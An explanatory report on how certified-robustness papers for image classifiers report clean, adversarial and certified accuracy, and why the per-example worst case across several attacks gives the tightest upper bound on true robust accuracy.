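# Reporting conservative adversarial accuracy in certified-robustness papers

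## What do the accuracy figures in a certified-robustness paper measure?

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and someone who knows the network can often make it return a different label by changing the picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove, for each test picture, that no such example exists.

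Authors in this field report a few percentages for each network, all from the same test set. One is the share of images that the network labels correctly, and another is the share whose labels come with a proof. Many authors list a third figure between these two, the share that withstood the attacks they ran. The figures appear in the same table and look alike, but they rest on different kinds of evidence, and the attack figure is the easiest to misread.

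### What the attacker may change

A proof of robustness requires a limit on how much an attacker may change the input. Authors set this limit with a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation radius ε, which is the largest size allowed. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, lists three norms in use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, such as one colour value of one pixel in a picture. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For an input with two coordinates, the permitted regions are a square, a disc and a diamond, respectively.

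The norm determines how an attacker may distribute changes across an image. An ℓ∞ attacker may alter every pixel at once as long as no colour value changes by more than the radius, while an ℓ2 attacker may concentrate the whole permitted change in a few pixels. Radii for ℓ∞ are usually given as fractions of 255, because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. At ε = 2/255, the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to two steps. A guarantee at that radius does not cover larger changes, such as turning a picture by a few degrees, which can change many pixels by far more than 2/255.

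### Four accuracies and their order

Take a test set of $N$ pictures, where picture $x_i$ has the correct label $y_i$. Let $c(x)$ be the label that the network returns for $x$, and let $B(x_i)$ be the set of all inputs within ε of $x_i$. Clean accuracy, also known as natural or standard accuracy, is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly as they stand:

$$\text{clean} = \tfrac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : c(x_i) = y_i\}$$

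True robust accuracy requires the correct label everywhere in the permitted region:

$$\text{true robust} = \tfrac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : c(x') = y_i \text{ for all } x' \in B(x_i)\}$$

This is the number everyone would like to have, and usually nobody has it, since $B(x_i)$ holds far more inputs than a computer could try. Authors approach it from two sides. On one side they run attacks. If $A_i$ is the finite set of inputs from $B(x_i)$ that the attacks tried, with the original $x_i$ among them, then

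$$\text{adversarial} = \tfrac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : c(a) = y_i \text{ for all } a \in A_i\}$$

On the other side they run a verifier, a program that attempts to prove that no permitted change alters the label:

$$\text{certified} = \tfrac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : \text{the verifier proves } c(x') = y_i \text{ for all } x' \in B(x_i)\}$$

All four divide by the whole test set, including the pictures that the network gets wrong from the start. From the definitions follows a fixed order:

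$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true robust} \;\le\; \text{adversarial} \;\le\; \text{clean}$$

The first inequality holds because a picture with a valid proof is robust. The second holds because a robust picture keeps its label on every input in $B(x_i)$, including the few in $A_i$. The third holds because $A_i$ includes the unchanged picture, so a picture that passes the attack test also passes the clean test.

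Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, place the true robust accuracy in an interval, with the verifier's count as the lower bound and the attack result as the upper bound. This order also provides a check on the software. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), the attack figure was higher than the certified figure at every radius tested. A lower attack figure at any radius would have meant that either the verifier had a bug or the attack had gone outside the permitted region.

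Some papers report error instead of accuracy, which swaps the upper and lower bounds. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports a test error of 1.06%, an error under attack of 2.11% and a verified error of 2.23% for one of its handwritten-digit networks. These correspond to 98.94% clean, 97.89% adversarial and 97.77% certified accuracy. The attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, and the proof gives an upper bound.

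The names for these figures also vary, and the same name can refer to different figures. Maleki and Adibi use "empirical robust accuracy" for the share that a verifier proves, whereas in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) the phrase means the share that survives a fixed set of attacks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) use "adversarial accuracy" only for the exact value, which this report calls true robust accuracy. A reader who meets an unfamiliar label does best to check how the authors computed the figure.

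### How an attack works, and what its failure means

Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input has the greatest effect. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their work on it. PGD needs a loss $L$, a smooth function that grows as the network becomes less confident in the correct label $y$. It starts at the original picture or at a random point nearby and repeats one update:

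$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the loss. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign, so every value moves by the same step size α. The projection $\Pi_{B(x)}$ then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its starting point. After each step, or at the end of the run, the attacker checks whether the label has changed.

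The number of PGD steps needed to fool a network varies widely from picture to picture. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended network at ε = 4/255 and needed a median of three steps per picture. They report that some pictures are misclassified only after thousands of steps. Authors who want a stronger test than PGD often use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020.

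A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on a given picture. It produces an altered picture, and anyone can measure its distance from the original and run the network on it to see the wrong label. An unsuccessful attack shows only that the inputs it tried did not work. Other inputs in the region remain untried, and Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst of them.

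Gowal and colleagues open their paper with an example of an attack missing an adversarial image. They ran PGD on a picture of a handwritten eight for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and a small network still classified it as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same region found a version that the network classifies as a two. Tjeng and colleagues measured how often PGD misses such images across a whole test set. For one digit classifier at ε = 0.1, their solver gave a definite result for all 10,000 test images, and the true adversarial error was 4.38%. PGD found an error of 4.11%, so it missed 27 images that an adversary could have changed to fool the classifier. The difference is small, but such misses always make a network look more robust than it is.

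### How a proof works

The cheapest way to prove something about a network is interval bound propagation, or IBP. Instead of a single input it sends a range of values through the network and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible result. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and offset $b$, Gowal and colleagues track the centre μ and the half-width $r$ of each range:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

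The usual nonlinear step between linear layers is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A larger input never gives a smaller output, so applying the ReLU to both ends of the input range gives the ends of the output range.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of methods for training provably robust networks, gives the example $y = 2 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, where each input can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and so does $y$. If $y$ is the correct class's score minus a rival class's score, this proves that the rival's score never exceeds the correct class's.

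Adding a second unit shows where the method loses precision. Let

$$y = 3 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

with the same inputs. IBP gives each ReLU the range 0 to 2 and concludes that $y$ lies between −1 and 3. Since −1 is negative, there is no proof. Yet the two units cannot both reach 2, because the first would need $x_2 = 1$ and the second $x_2 = -1$. Their sum never exceeds 2, so $y$ never drops below 1 and the input is perfectly robust. IBP treats the two ranges as if they were independent and so allows for a worst case that cannot occur.

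PGD can miss adversarial examples on the same network. Lowering the constant from 3 to 1.5 reduces the smallest value of $y$ to −0.5, for instance at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, so adversarial examples now exist. If PGD starts at $x_1 = -0.5$, $x_2 = 0$, both units receive a negative number and output zero. Small changes to the input then have no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. If it starts at $x_1 = 0.5$ instead, it moves directly to an adversarial example. The region where the gradient is zero covers a quarter of the permitted square, so an attack with a single random start fails one time in four, even though the input is not robust.

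Some verifiers are better than IBP but need more computation. Li and colleagues require that a deterministic verifier never certify an input that has an adversarial example within the radius. (Randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, relaxes this to a guarantee that holds with high probability.) A verifier is complete if it fails to certify an input only when an adversarial example exists. When an incomplete verifier fails to certify an input, it can mean either that the input is not robust or that the bounds were too loose. Complete verification is NP-complete, so no known method handles every large network in reasonable time. The strongest current programs combine quick bounds with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, and stop at a time limit. Gowal and colleagues conservatively counted an image as attackable when time ran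 out.

Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network. Mao and colleagues checked the same network with three verifiers. IBP alone certified 0.62% of the test pictures. CROWN-IBP, which replaces part of the interval arithmetic with tighter linear bounds, certified 23.31%, and the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB certified 64.41%. The network's true robust accuracy did not change. A low certified figure may reflect a weak verifier, just as a high adversarial figure may reflect a weak attack.

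### Two ways to train for robustness

Both kinds of training start from the same goal of choosing the network's weights θ so that the average loss is small even when an attacker picks the worst permitted change to each picture. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as a minimum over a maximum.

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network. Computing the inner maximum is as hard as a complete proof, so adversarial training and certified training both approximate it. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on each training image and uses the loss at the point the attack finds, which is a lower bound on the true maximum. Certified training computes the loss from proven bounds, usually those of IBP, which gives an upper bound.

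The consequences differ a good deal. Adversarial training yields networks that hold up well against attacks, but verifiers can rarely prove much about them. Training on IBP bounds alone yields networks that are easy to verify and noticeably worse at labelling ordinary pictures. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, traces how recent methods mix the two. One of them, MTL-IBP, simply takes a weighted average:

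$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{PGD}}$$

The α here is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the step size of the attack.

### Reading one row

Mao and colleagues used MTL-IBP to train the network they tested with three verifiers. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and tested it at ε = 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The IBP loss had a weight of only 0.01, which helps to explain why IBP alone could prove so little about the network. In their table, the network has 78.82% clean, 67.69% adversarial and 64.41% certified accuracy. The test set has 10,000 pictures, so each percentage point is 100 pictures.

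| Outcome | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Wrong label without any change | 2,118 |
| Correct at first, broken by an attack | 1,113 |
| Survived the attacks, no proof | 328 |
| Proven robust | 6,441 |

The clean figure is measured directly on this test set. The same architecture reaches 91.27% with standard training, so the difference shows how much clean accuracy was lost in making robustness provable. The size of that loss is partly the authors' choice. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) points out that settings such as α trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and that a single reported configuration can mislead a reader who wants to rank methods. The inventors of MTL-IBP had published a different balance for the same task, with 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy.

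If the verifier's code is correct, the certified figure means that 6,441 of these pictures are safe from every attack within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee does not cover a radius of 3/255 or other kinds of changes.

The adversarial accuracy of 67.69% shows only that the network gives a wrong answer somewhere within the radius on at least 3,231 of the 10,000 pictures. It does not show that the network is robust on the rest, because 328 of those have neither a proof nor a counterexample. The true robust accuracy is between 64.41% and 67.69%, and a stronger attack or a stronger verifier could narrow this 3.28-point gap.

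With a gap that narrow, the attack figure adds little to what the proof already established. The gap is much wider for ordinary adversarial training, which the same table lists at 88.67% clean, 72.41% adversarial and roughly 0% certified accuracy. The certified figure is roughly zero because the verifier, given 1,000 seconds per picture, could not certify any of the first ten, and Mao and colleagues then stopped trying. This is not evidence that the network is fragile. Li and colleagues note that complete verifiers have confirmed high robustness for some small networks with strong empirical defences, so a true value not far below 72.41% is plausible. But the table gives no useful lower limit, so any claim that this network is more robust than the MTL-IBP one relies entirely on how hard the attackers tried.

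## Which attack figures do certified-robustness papers publish?

Authors who train networks for certification compete mainly on certified accuracy, then on clean accuracy. Some don't report adversarial accuracy at all. Others measure it with a single attack or a standard suite, and a few combine several searches and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds. An adversarial accuracy of 68% is weaker evidence of robustness after one short attack than after a thorough search, so readers need to know which attacks the authors ran. The papers discussed here cover networks with deterministic proofs, and most date from 2024 to 2026.

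### AutoAttack next to the certificate

The recent papers mostly use AutoAttack. Croce and Hein built it from attacks that need no tuning, so authors who use the standard version do not choose the number of steps or restarts.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) use it throughout their experiments in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Their method, AD-CERT, trains a student network with two losses at once. One is the IBP loss. The other penalizes differences between the class probabilities the student gives attacked pictures and those an adversarially trained teacher network gives the clean ones. They evaluate on the validation sets of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (200 classes), each with 10,000 pictures.

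They evaluate each picture in a fixed sequence. If the network mislabels the clean picture, they mark it as uncertified. Otherwise they run AutoAttack, and only if it finds no adversarial example do they run the verifiers, in order of increasing computation: IBP, two methods based on linear bounds, and a complete branch-and-bound search. The last stage may take up to 400 seconds, and the whole sequence up to 1,000 seconds per picture.

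Attacking first saves time, because no sound verifier could certify a picture that an attack has already broken. But the verifier is then never run on the broken pictures, so the AutoAttack figure can't fall below the certified figure, even if the verifier has a bug. An attack figure above the certified one is therefore no evidence that the software works. To get that evidence, the authors would have to run the verifier on some of the broken pictures too.

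Melis and colleagues define their attack figure as the share of images that AutoAttack could not break. If the branch-and-bound search finds an adversarial example that AutoAttack missed, the image gets no certificate but still counts toward this share.

The paper's attack figures matter most where its certified figures are uninformative. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher has 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack and roughly 0% certified accuracy, while the student has 68.39% and 65.08%. Only the attack figures show how much of the teacher's resistance to attack the student kept. Another experiment removed the IBP loss. A student that imitated the teacher only on clean images reached 89.89% clean accuracy but 30.72% under AutoAttack, while one that imitated it on attacked images reached 73.62% under AutoAttack. The paper gives no certified figures for these students, so the conclusion that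 imitation must include attacked images rests entirely on the AutoAttack results.

De Palma also trains students from adversarially trained teachers, but has them imitate the teacher's internal activations instead of its class probabilities. His main tables give AutoAttack accuracy with a 95% confidence interval, averaged over six training runs for his main method, CC-Dist, and over four for the other methods he tested. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CC-Dist reaches 70.62 ± 0.17%, against 69.03 ± 0.31% for the same training without a teacher. The intervals reflect variation between training runs and don't account for adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses, which raise the reported accuracy in every run.

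Elsewhere in the same paper, a graph of the effect of the teacher's weight in the loss uses the attacks built into the verifier, and a comparison of teachers on TinyImageNet uses PGD with 40 steps. One of these teachers seems to appear in two tables, since both list a clean accuracy of 47.18%. Its accuracy is 36.07% under PGD and 34.17% under AutoAttack, a difference of 190 images in 10,000.

Two figures in the same row can also come from different numbers of test images. De Palma computed AutoAttack accuracy on the full evaluation sets, which hold 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and 50,000 for a reduced version of ImageNet. Branch and bound is very slow on adversarially trained networks, so in the table that compares students with teachers he certified only the first 500 images, as a footnote explains. In that table the TinyImageNet student has 32.6% certified accuracy and 32.30%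 AutoAttack accuracy, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same images. On the full set, the student's certified accuracy is 27.88%. Subtracting one column from the other gives the undecided share only if both cover the same images.

In an earlier paper, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, the attack figure is the main result. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) asked whether certified training can make networks more resistant to attacks, regardless of what a verifier can prove about them. They judged their networks mainly by AutoAttack and reported means over five runs with 95% intervals. They used PGD with 7 steps in an exploratory graph, and with 50 steps both in graphs that plot it alongside AutoAttack and when choosing settings for two of their datasets.

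De Palma and colleagues chose their settings on data held out from training and then measured the final networks on the test sets. In the 2026 paper, De Palma tuned directly on the evaluation sets, as earlier work on certified training had done. This keeps the comparison with that work fair. But because each method is reported with the settings that happened to suit those images, all the results are probably a little too high, and a stronger attack would not remove that bias.

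### Adding the verifier's own search

A verifier based on branch and bound can also serve as an attack. For each case it examines, it bounds how far the correct class's score could fall relative to the other classes' scores. If the bound doesn't rule out a wrong label, the verifier can run the network on a promising input from that case. Given unlimited time, a complete search is guaranteed either to prove every case safe or to find a real adversarial example, whereas PGD has no such guarantee.

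Mao and colleagues use this search in their benchmark, combining PGD with the branch-and-bound attack of their verifier, MN-BaB, for networks trained for certification. They use AutoAttack for adversarially trained networks. They judge the two tests to be about equally strong in practice, but consider the combination "slightly stronger on models trained by certified training algorithms" because the branch-and-bound search is complete.

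This comes close to an explicit policy of reporting the lowest figure. The benchmark is about certified training, and for networks trained that way its authors chose the attack they expected to break more pictures. They did not report the full per-example worst case, which would mean also running AutoAttack on those networks and counting a picture as broken if any attack succeeds. The verifier's search would probably have added little on adversarially trained networks, since the verifier made so little progress on them.

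The adversarial column in their table therefore contains results from two different tests. If they are right about which test is stronger, the difference slightly disadvantages the networks trained for certification. It could then partly explain a narrow win for adversarial training, but not a win for a network trained for certification.

Readers can easily mistake this benchmark's training attack settings for its evaluation settings. Its list of training settings gives 3 restarts and between 1 and 10 steps for the attack that runs inside the training loop. A weak attack can be the better choice in training. Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP generally did best with a single step and that more steps lowered its certified accuracy. In an evaluation, accuracy under a single-step attack would mostly reflect how weak the attack was.

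Melis and colleagues built AD-CERT on this benchmark's software and used the same seven-layer architecture, but they tested their students with AutoAttack, so their attack figures for certified networks are not directly comparable with the benchmark's. The figures for most of the teachers are comparable, because Melis and colleagues took these networks already trained from the benchmark and list the same AutoAttack results to two decimal places, for instance 33.16% on TinyImageNet.

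### A single attack

Attack figures have a somewhat different role in work on Lipschitz-bounded networks. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose the correct class leads its closest rival by a margin $m$, and the margin can shrink by at most $K$ for each unit of change in the input. Then no change smaller than

$$r = \frac{m}{K}$$

can alter the label. Once $K$ is known, a single run of the network gives a certified radius for a picture, with no search at all.

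Computing $K$ exactly is NP-hard, so authors use an upper bound, often the product of the individual layers' constants. This bound may be far too large, which makes the certified radius too small. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which deals with networks that label every pixel of an image, uses adversarial attacks to test how tight the bounds are. If an attack succeeds just outside the certified radius, the bound must be nearly exact.

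A weak attack is less of a worry when it is used to check how tight a certified bound is. It leaves a wide gap between what it can break and what the certificate covers, so the bound looks looser than it is, which undercuts a claim that the bound is tight. A weak attack would help a claim that the network is robust, because it would raise the reported adversarial accuracy.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), a method for estimating Lipschitz constants around a given input, uses only PGD in its attack test. It attacks two networks in the ℓ2 norm at eight radii, halving from 1/2 to 1/256, and records how often each network fails. It finds that these failure rates agree with its Lipschitz estimates. The comparison depends on PGD working about equally well on both networks. If one network had gradients that made PGD less effective, it would look more robust than it is, and the agreement would be weaker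 evidence for the estimates.

How misleading a single attack's result can be depends on the attack. *LiST* (2026), a training method for Lipschitz-bounded networks, lists FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack as commonly used attacks. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Accuracy under any of the three is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but the FGSM bound can be too loose to be of much use.

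De Palma and colleagues show how this happens when FGSM is also used in training. They trained a standard image network on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. At ε = 8/255, accuracy under multi-step attacks collapsed to nearly zero about halfway through, while FGSM accuracy on the training images jumped. At ε = 24/255, the network had no resistance to multi-step attacks by the third epoch, yet its FGSM accuracy was high. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. A paper that reported only FGSM accuracy would make such a network look robust.

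PGD was the usual attack in early work on certified training. Gowal and colleagues ran it 10 times with 200 steps each, for up to 2,000 gradient steps per image. Li and colleagues used 100 steps in the benchmark that accompanies their survey. Gowal's test was demanding by the standards of 2018, and it still takes far more steps than the 40-step PGD in De Palma's comparison of teachers. But every restart maximizes the same loss, so if misleading gradients make one run fail, the other nine may well fail too.

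AutoAttack has since become the usual choice. It adds random search to gradient-based steps, and De Palma and colleagues call it "the standard way to reliably evaluate empirical robustness". Benchmarks of certified training now also use the verifier's own search. Mao and colleagues call the survey's benchmark outdated because its best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 is 51%, whereas later methods exceed 62%.

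### Tables without an attack figure

Some comparisons contain no attack results. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025), which proposes a way to build networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, ranks competing designs by clean accuracy and by certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 255/255. These rankings are sound, since certified accuracy needs no attack to confirm it, but they do not show whether a design with a low certified score is fragile or just hard to prove robust.

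Papers that report attack figures elsewhere also leave them out of comparisons with earlier work. Melis and colleagues and De Palma both use AutoAttack in their experiments, but their tables comparing the new method with the published literature give only clean and certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues compare their clean and certified results with those from earlier papers, but give adversarial accuracy only for their own results. This is probably because older attack figures came from different attacks and would not be comparable. However, authors routinely copy certified figures from paper to paper, even though these depend on the verifier and its time limit, as Mao and colleagues complain.

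Leaving out the attack column can change which network looks more robust. In the literature comparison by Melis and colleagues for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy, which is the robust accuracy verifiers could prove, is 65.08% for AD-CERT and 64.60% for CC-Dist, so AD-CERT leads by about half a point. The AutoAttack figures appear in other tables, one of them in De Palma's paper, and are 68.39% for AD-CERT and 70.71% for CC-Dist, which puts CC-Dist ahead by more than two points. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified and AutoAttack figures, so either network could be the more robust one.

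### How common each practice is

Because authors switch between practices within a paper, it makes more sense to sort the individual results than the papers.

| Practice | Where it occurs |
|---|---|
| No attack figure | The rankings in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*; the literature comparisons of Melis and colleagues and De Palma |
| One attack | *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*; Gowal and colleagues; Li and colleagues; some secondary results of De Palma and of De Palma and colleagues |
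| Standard suite (AutoAttack) | The main experiments of Melis and colleagues, De Palma, and De Palma and colleagues; the adversarially trained networks of Mao and colleagues |
| Combination that includes the verifier's search | The networks trained for certification of Mao and colleagues |

Four of these eight works use AutoAttack for at least some of their networks, and three use PGD for their attack figures. Only the benchmark by Mao and colleagues combines the verifier's search with another attack to compute its published adversarial accuracy. AutoAttack counts an example as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, so authors who use it report a worst case over only those four attacks.

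The sample is small and does not cover the whole field. The four works that use AutoAttack are closely connected. De Palma wrote or co-wrote two of them, and Melis and colleagues built on the software and trained networks of Mao and colleagues. All four study the ℓ∞ norm and include the same seven-layer architecture. They may all use AutoAttack partly because they come from one research community with shared habits and code. Groups that work on Lipschitz bounds or the ℓ2 norm may well make different choices.

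## Why report the lowest of several attack results?

Different attacks on the same network usually give different accuracies, because each attack searches the permitted region differently. An author who has run four attacks must decide which of the four figures to publish. Choosing the lowest may look like cherry-picking, because if someone weighs a parcel four times on a scale that errs at random in both directions, the average is a good estimate and the lowest reading is biased.

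An attack can miss adversarial examples, but a valid attack cannot find one that does not exist, so its errors only make a model look more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) contrast this with ordinary testing, where the loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. The loss under an attack is biased downwards from the true worst case. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack, and it can be large. PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, kept 75% accuracy in a rerun of its original evaluation and less than 10% under a stronger, gradient-free attack.

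Suppose one valid attack leaves a network with 60% accuracy and a second leaves it with 55%. Each result is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and 55% is the tighter one. The average, 57.5%, is also a correct upper bound, but it is looser than 55%. A third valid attack can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. If it is weak and leaves 80% accuracy, it uses computing time but the bound stays at 55%.

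In *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library for attacks, Goodfellow (2018) criticises papers that list many attack results without concluding that the lowest one is what matters. In a hypothetical example, a model has 99% clean accuracy and keeps 97%, 89% and 1% accuracy under three attacks. The defence has failed, because a real attacker would choose the third attack, but a reader may think the model is fairly robust because the other two mostly failed.

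### Two ways to take the minimum

The lowest accuracy in such a list is still not the best bound its author could give. Number the attacks from 1 to $K$, and let $s_{ik}$ be 1 if the network still labels picture $i$ correctly after attack $k$, and 0 if not. A picture that the network gets wrong from the start scores 0 for every attack. The lowest single-attack accuracy averages over pictures first and then takes the minimum:

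$$\text{lowest single attack} = \min_k \; \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_{ik}$$

The per-example worst case takes the minimum for each picture first, so a picture counts as broken if any attack breaks it:

$$\text{per-example worst case} = \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \min_k \, s_{ik}$$

This is also a valid upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the network demonstrably mislabels every picture that scores 0, either as it stands or after some attack. It is never higher than the lowest single-attack accuracy. For any picture $i$ and any attack $k$, the smallest score that picture $i$ gets from any attack is at most $s_{ik}$. Averaging over all pictures gives

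$$\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \min_j \, s_{ij} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_{ik}$$

The left side does not depend on $k$, so the inequality holds for every attack, including the one that leaves the lowest accuracy. The left side equals that lowest accuracy only if a single attack breaks every picture that any of the attacks breaks.

Suppose a network labels ten pictures correctly. Attack A makes it mislabel pictures 1 to 4, and attack B makes it mislabel pictures 1, 2, 3 and 5.

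| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | broken | broken | broken | broken | survives | survive | 60% |
| Attack B | broken | broken | broken | survives | broken | survive | 60% |
| Either | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | survive | 50% |

The lowest single-attack accuracy is 60%, and the per-example worst-case accuracy is 50%. A reader could not work out the second figure from the two attacks' separate accuracies. If both attacks had broken the same four pictures, the combined accuracy would be 60%, and if each had broken a different four, it would be 20%. Calculating the combined accuracy requires the results for each picture, which in practice only the authors have.

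Goodfellow, who calls the method attack bundling, shows how far the lowest single-attack accuracy can be from the combined accuracy. If ten attacks each break a different one of ten pictures, accuracy is 90% under each attack and 0% under the combination. As the number of pictures grows, with one such attack per picture, the lowest single-attack accuracy approaches 100% while the combined accuracy stays at zero. The same reasoning applies to random restarts, since running PGD from ten starting points amounts to running ten attacks.

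Croce and Hein (2020) used the per-example rule when they introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and also published each attack's separate result. For the second of two CIFAR-10 models by Wang and Zhang, the best single attack left 29.10% accuracy and the four attacks together left 26.93%. The difference is 217 of the 10,000 test images, which the best single attack failed to break but at least one of the others broke. For a model by Rice and colleagues, the best single attack left 53.43% and the combination 53.42%, a difference of one image.

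Most of their results resemble the second case. They tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, and combining the attacks lowered the measured accuracy by less than 0.1 points for 14 models and by more than 0.5 points for five. But for all five, the original papers had reported accuracies at least 23 points higher than those measured with AutoAttack. Combining attacks thus helped most on models whose first evaluations were badly wrong, and an author cannot know beforehand whether a new model is one of these.

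*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a widely cited guide to testing defences, advises reporting the worst case across attacks for each example, and calls this "strictly more useful" than reporting per attack. It concedes that the result for the worst single attack is often very close to the combined figure. Reporting per example also gives each defence a single figure, which avoids a common confusion in comparisons where one defence does better against attack X and another does better against attack Y. Such a result does not show which defence is more robust, especially if one of the attacks is weak.

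*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) evaluates 576 attacks and finds that none is optimal by its definition. It concludes that an ensemble best describes the optimal attack, which is a reason to run several attacks instead of looking for the best one and running only that.

Even a large ensemble of attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) cites an earlier test of a digit classifier that took the best result of 11 attacks for each image. In the ℓ2 norm at ε = 1.5, the classifier's accuracy was 35% under those attacks, but 25.8% under the paper's new attack alone. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of AutoAttack, which gives users no way to check how far its result is from the worst case.

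### What counts as conservative depends on the claim

A conservative estimate errs against the author's claim. If the claim is that a model is robust, the author should report the lowest valid attack result, because a weak attack overstates robustness. Even the lowest result is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, so any error still favours the author. Only certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, errs on the safe side.

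A weak attack hurts a paper that claims its certificate is tight, as in the tests of Lipschitz bounds described earlier. The claim means that few images are robust but lack a proof. The exact share of such images is unknown, but it cannot exceed the undecided share, which is adversarial accuracy minus certified accuracy. Reporting the lowest attack result makes the undecided share smaller and so supports the claim. This is honest because no valid attack can push the undecided share below the true share of robust images without a proof.

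A weak attack also makes the test of tightness nearly useless. For a digit network trained for provable ℓ2 robustness, Croce, Rauber and Hein report results from 29.8% to 69.0% across six attack configurations at ε = 2.0. The same certificate would look about 39 points looser if compared with the highest figure instead of the lowest.

Some authors want to show that a certificate understates how robust a model is. A weak attack makes this easier to show because it overstates the model's robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a margin of up to 30 points between robustness under attack and certified accuracy, and takes it as a sign that the statistical bound behind the certificate is conservative. But the paper used a transfer attack, in which PGD searched for adversarial inputs on a substitute model and the classifier under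 test only received the results. Every adversarial input that such an attack misses widens the margin, just as a conservative bound would. The figure for robustness under attack also leaves out inputs that the classifier got wrong without any attack, which raises it further.

When an author claims that their model beats a baseline, an error counts against the claim if it understates the model's accuracy or overstates the baseline's. An author could therefore be very conservative by attacking the baseline weakly, but the comparison would then be of little use. Carlini and colleagues advise authors to use the lowest known figure for earlier work as well. If a defence was first reported at 99% accuracy and later attacks reduced it to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

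To prove that one model is more robust than another, its certified accuracy must exceed the other's adversarial accuracy. Two attack figures are not enough, since both are upper bounds on robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's results for nine MNIST models at ε = 0.3, a model by Zhang and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 93.32%, and no other model kept more than 92.83% under AutoAttack, so it is provably the most robust of the nine on that test set.

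That proof needed a strong attack on the competitors. One of them, an IBP-trained network by Gowal and colleagues, kept at least 93.93% accuracy under each of the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. Only the fourth, Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, lowered its accuracy below 93.32%.

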